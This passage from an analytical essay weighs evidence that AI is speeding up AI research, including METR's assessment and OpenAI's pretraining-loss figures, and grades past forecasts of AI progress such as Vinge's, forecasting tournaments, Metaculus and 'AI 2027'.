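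A single unusually good model could also make a trend look steeper. Anthropic's Mythos models scored well above their predecessors, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that METR's data fit quite well if scores jumped when Mythos arrived and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that scores had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend, and raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

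If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training computing as well as software. If computing grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
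2. Software progress depends about equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. If only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier improvements sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers may need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a productivity gain of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure but far above Kwa's estimate from a few months earlier. AI improved in the meantime, and Kwa counted only its help with coding, but the gap is still too large to give much confidence in either calculation. If Cotra is wrong about the gain, something besides AI's help with labour must have caused part of the doubling.

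The third step fits Naam's warning that AI could do a growing share of the research without progress speeding up. Human staff are growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to give researchers more and more help to keep progress at twice its old pace. If AI gave only that much help, a loop would already be operating, but the rising difficulty of research would offset all the extra help.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

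OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of development in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further to reason and follow instructions. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all AI companies should report how well their models predict text after pretraining alone. He published OpenAI's figures even though this helps competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

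The measure is log-perplexity, often called loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss. Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the text that came next rose from about 37% to about 47%.

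Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months.

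Training in step-by-step reasoning can't explain this change, because that training comes after pretraining, and Pachocki notes that reasoning doesn't lower the loss. So nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic's acceleration wouldn't work for OpenAI's. Steady growth in computing power can't explain the change either. Under the usual scaling laws, which are fitted to earlier training runs, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of the computing power, so the decline in loss should have slowed. OpenAI must have found better methods or data, or expanded its training runs much faster than before.

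The sevenfold difference is partly due to slow progress in the earlier period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, as much as the first line falls in over three and a half years, so base models must have improved very little for most of the time between GPT-4 and 2026. A company that spent those years on reasoning and on smaller, cheaper models would show a plateau like this, then a steep drop in loss when it returned to large-scale pretraining. The test text also comes entirely from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code might do better on it without predicting other text any better.

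The loss figures are therefore good evidence that one part of OpenAI's research has sped up, but they don't show who or what did the work. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a straight line after February 2026, so their calculation describes a change to a faster pace but can't show whether that pace is still rising. METR's comparison of two periods at Anthropic has the same limitation.

### How opinions have changed

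A year before these measurements, AI researchers were divided over whether automating their work would lead to an intelligence explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the rest were academics. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to become good at coding first and then gradually take over research, but they disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. One company researcher compared the singularity to an event horizon, much as Vinge's readers had, and said, "I just, like, can't see what it looks like".

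These proportions don't represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal connections and recommendations, so people already interested in the question were more likely to take part. The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to restrict models that could do AI research to internal use, which would leave outsiders with steadily worse evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

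In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel explained why he had become much more confident that an intelligence explosion was coming. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI might equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He cites METR's assessment, Anthropic's 26%, and a report that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in a single summer. Spending on agents shows how much work the researchers gave them, but not how useful that work was.

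Patel's main argument comes from mathematics. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that AI showed little sign of asking powerful new questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either, and that AI research needs these abilities even less, because mathematicians want to understand things while AI companies mostly want cheaper training or better models. He thinks someone persistent enough could find many improvements by combining existing ideas. For example, a researcher he knows argues that people could have invented the transformer two years sooner, because the central idea was already familiar.

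The best reply is that checking a result can take far more computing power in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, however many attempts it took to find the proof. A new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and testing it on a large model takes a great deal of computing power. A shortage of computing power for experiments could therefore hold back AI research far more than it held back mathematics, unless better researchers need many fewer experiments.

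Mathematics is also a poor model of AI improving itself. AI got better at it because companies built better models, and proving a theorem about fluids doesn't usually help anyone build the next one. Still, the field changed quickly once capable AI arrived, which is a good reason to expect faster AI research. To conclude that an explosion would follow, Patel also needs improvements to keep coming at least as fast as the easy ones run out. The transformer example suggests that a harder search could have brought one discovery forward by two years, but it doesn't indicate how many such discoveries are left.

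### Timing the loop

A company could look for a self-feeding loop by timing several rounds of improvement while keeping everything else constant, including the number of chips and the team of people. Its current model would try to double the efficiency of a training program. The company would then use the improved program to train a new model on the same chips, and the new model would try to double the efficiency again.

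Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If the next two take five and four months, the loop is speeding itself up, because neither the chips nor the team has grown. If they also take six months each, each model's greater ability is only making up for the greater difficulty of the work. If they take seven and nine months, the loop is slowing down, even if AI does all the research. A single shorter doubling wouldn't be enough to show that the loop is speeding itself up, because a one-off discovery could produce it.

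The company should also give the old and new models the same starting program and compare how much each improves it. As Liu and colleagues pointed out, a more capable model isn't necessarily better at producing further improvements. If the old model improves the program as much as the new one does, the rounds got faster for some reason other than the new model being better at research.

This test would take more than a year at these speeds, and a company might not want to reserve valuable chips for it. The company could get a rougher answer by recording, for every new model, how long the software improvements took, how many people worked on them and how much computing power the experiments used. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have. Those evaluators could publish how the time per doubling changed, adjusted for staff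 and computing power, without revealing the methods behind the improvements.

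## How well the forecasts have done

Without timings like these, forecasters have had to rely on rougher evidence. Their record still offers a test of the idea of a horizon. If a horizon were close, forecasts should be getting worse, with larger errors on shorter-range forecasts and more disagreement among informed people. The test is limited because the record covers the approach to superintelligence, not what would come after it.

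### Good's date and Vinge's range

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. One miss doesn't prove that his probability was wrong, since an event with a 55% chance fails to happen 45% of the time, but the forecast can still be given a Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If Good meant 55%, he scores 0.55², or 0.30. If he meant 90%, he scores 0.81.

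In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. He also claimed that the technological means to create it would exist within thirty years, which meant by March 2023. That forecast did worse, since language models still made mistakes in simple addition that year. A defender could say that the means existed but nobody had yet used them properly, which is hard to refute because "means" is so vague.

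Vinge gave definite years for the arrival of superhuman AI because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it for thirty years. He mostly extrapolated from the steady improvement in computer hardware. Vinge is best known for calling the future unknowable, but if superhuman AI arrives by 2030, his will be one of the better long-range forecasts of its arrival, even though his 25-year range was wide.

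### What the tournaments found

Single predictions by famous people are poor evidence, because people remember the striking ones. Tournaments avoid this by putting the same questions to many forecasters and scoring all the answers. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects and others superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

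Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. Good's forecast scores better than either, even if he was 90% sure of it.

The forecasters also underestimated language models' scores on three tests, of competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and comprehension of long texts. On average, superforecasters had given each of these three results and the Olympiad result a 9.7% probability, and experts had given each 24.6%. The four errors aren't independent, because better language models raise all four results. Anyone who underestimated the models was likely to get every question wrong.

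Forecasters made the same error in an earlier contest, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that progress on several tests was at the far optimistic end of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters underestimated it the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while those of superforecasters were still too low. Knowing the field seems to have helped people correct their forecasts, although in the 2022 tournament experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

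### Mathematics as a test

Famous unsolved problems are useful for testing forecasts because people have predicted when they would be solved, and it is fairly clear when somebody solves one. The best known are the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, earlier than experts in two surveys had thought likely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, produced earlier forecasts. In LEAP's *Wave 2*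 (2025), about a year before AI solved the problem, 277 experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

Some of the experts' reasons have held up better than others. The low forecasters often said that such problems need deep new concepts, which they doubted current kinds of AI could produce. One of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. The high forecasters often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one, later identified as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it first, twenty months after he spoke. But many low forecasters also pointed out that the prize rules require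 at least two years of checking after publication, so their forecasts were partly about how long the prize process would take.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and is probably the most famous of the seven. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

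Just before the announcement that the Riemann Hypothesis had been proved, forecasters on Metaculus were predicting an AI proof in about 2035. In July they had still been predicting the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many users don't update their old forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. Claude did no better. When someone asked it about a proof within a 40-day window, it put the chance at 0.05%. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was not taking the question as a hint that a proof might already exist.

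On 6 October OpenAI had already released 722 manuscripts that solved open problems, including one on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Even so, Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writes that Alpöge's announcement was a huge surprise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

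Forecasters did much better on a question without a date. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI (isinlor, 2020). Many evidently thought AI could do it and were wrong mainly about when.

### Which way the errors lean

Recent forecasts of how well AI would do on tests have mostly been too low. Todd reviewed 18 months of them, including his own. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

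In the 2022 tournament, the same forecasters were much too hopeful about green technology, so the errors described above weren't due to general pessimism about technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Prominent individuals have tended to err the other way, expecting too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows twelve well-known predictions, of which five had come due by August. Only the prediction of the Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four, all premature, were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that same year. Five is a small sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest claims. Some of the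 failed predictions were also only early, since by Narayanan's account AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, it will take six to eighteen.

Forecasts about the wider economy have held up best. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't had one. So although AI's measured abilities have tended to arrive sooner than forecasters expected, the same isn't true of everything about AI.

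### The record of "AI 2027"

Most forecasts consist of one number, but "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was a detailed story in which AI automates coding and this leads to superintelligence during 2027. One of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published an earlier scenario about the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed. The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later.

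In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace on average, with large differences between quantities. At that rate, twelve months in the scenario take about eighteen in reality. They later raised the average to about 75%.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
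| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Grading your own forecasts is awkward even when you do it honestly. For the length of coding tasks, the writers found that progress was at 104% of the pace in the model they had meant to use, but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

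Critics thought the 65% was too generous. A review on the blog Second Thoughts objected that it came mostly from measures such as test scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the world. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by the writers' own estimate that speedup was only 17% of the predicted level. The forecasting group FutureSearch doubted that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for its own use, as the scenario requires, when it could make so much money from customers.

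The first criticism was a good one in early 2026, but by November the same measure put reality five months ahead of the scenario, because METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The change of method may explain some of this swing, since the earlier figure was the writers' own estimate and the later one depends on METR's analysis of test scores. FutureSearch was right that revenue would matter a great deal, but growing revenue doesn't seem to have stopped AI companies from speeding up their research.

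### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project first moved its forecast dates later, then earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought that an automated coder, an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it, was as likely to arrive after late 2029 as before. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and said they felt somewhat more confident.

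Less than three months later they made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, since a company would have to prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

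Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the AI Futures Project's revision. In August, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was less than 4% even in the project's most aggressive forecast. The forecasters therefore kept only those of their model's simulated futures that matched the new figure. In half of these, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates got later. The revision therefore depends heavily on METR's assessment, which has a wide margin of error. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

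### Extending a trend or asking an expert

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot but still didn't beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

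*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave a reason to expect something like this. Nobody can predict when a particular breakthrough will come, but over longer periods progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular. An expert who focuses on the missing breakthrough may therefore forecast less accurately than someone who simply extends the trend line.

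Forecasting by extending a trend still requires choosing which trend to extend. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster for about a year, and Todd couldn't tell whether this would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new one. The choice of trend can change a forecast greatly. At the slow end of METR's range, task length doubles every seven months and grows about sevenfold in twenty months. At the fast end, it doubles every four months and grows 32-fold. A trend can also fit the data well for decades and then fail, as von Foerster's did.

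Even a correct trend line for the length of tasks AI can complete may not show when AI will automate coding. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues called METR's trend serviceable but said it had huge weaknesses as a guide to automated coding. Nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to manage before a company could do without its engineers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Lifland and colleagues came to prefer a trend in how much AI speeds engineers up. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and three doublings would bring it to 4, making them five times as fast as they are without AI. This measure is closer to what the forecast is about, but estimates of it rely heavily on engineers' self-reports.

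In November the project's simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They agree more closely than one might expect, but several use the same company's data, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Poor models or a horizon

Repeated errors in one direction suggest that the model is bad and that a better one could predict the outcome. A watch that always runs ten minutes slow is still useful once you know about the error. If the future were impossible to forecast, the errors should fall in both directions, and nobody should be able to learn from them.

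Some forecasters have learned from their mistakes. Todd found two in his early forecasts. One was to expect AI progress to fall back to its old trend. The other was to treat gains in test scores as linear. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. The AI Futures Project's model included outcomes like the one that happened, but gave them too low a probability.

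The strongest evidence for a horizon is how short the notice has become. The project's model proved badly wrong within three months, and Metaculus was still off by about nine years on the Riemann hypothesis within days of the proof. But somebody already knew much of what the forecasters didn't. Alpöge's own timeline dates the proof of a more general result to 16 November, four days before he told the public, and he was using an unreleased Anthropic model. A forecaster inside the company would have done far better, so these misses are a reason to want more disclosure, not evidence that nobody could have known.

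Prediction markets have also become more volatile. In the week after the proof, the price of a bet that P versus NP would be settled before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is another Millennium problem, about whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one is an overreaction. If forecasters start to overshoot as often as they undershoot, there will be less reason to think they have a simple bias that can be corrected.

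The evidence on disagreement is mixed. In 2025, the most confident tenth of LEAP's experts gave AI at least a 95% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least confident tenth gave it 10% or less. Showing that disagreement is widening would require asking the same people the same question again. Disagreement has narrowed within the AI Futures Project. In February, Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in 2029 and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s, but by November both expected something harder than that in 2027. They are colleagues who share a model and read the same METR report, so their agreement is weak evidence about experts in general.

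Fast growth alone could also make forecasts worse, even without a horizon. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", which combines more chips, better chips and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. They warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", so a median forecast may be of little use for decisions. They single out recursive self-improvement as the factor that could raise the growth rate.

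Suppose effective compute grows somewhere between fivefold and twentyfold a year. The highest estimate is then 4 times the lowest after one year, about 1,000 times after five, and about a million times after ten. The predicted dates differ much less, because effective compute takes 2.3 years to grow a thousandfold at the higher rate and 4.3 years at the lower. So a forecaster could be far off about how much effective compute there will be in 2036 and still be right to within two years about when it will have grown a thousandfold. This works only while the rate stays within the range. If recursive self-improvement pushes it higher, the predicted dates will be too late, as they have been in most recent forecasts of AI's abilities.

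AI might also eventually improve the forecasts. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an AI forecaster that learns from the outcomes of its earlier predictions. It ranked first on a public leaderboard for three weeks in a row, but the leaderboard's questions are about the coming week.

These results don't test forecasts of what a superintelligence would do. The 2022 tournament also asked about long-term risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy about the near future with their views on dangers up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so being right about AI's test scores doesn't yet make anyone a better guide to what happens after AI surpasses people.
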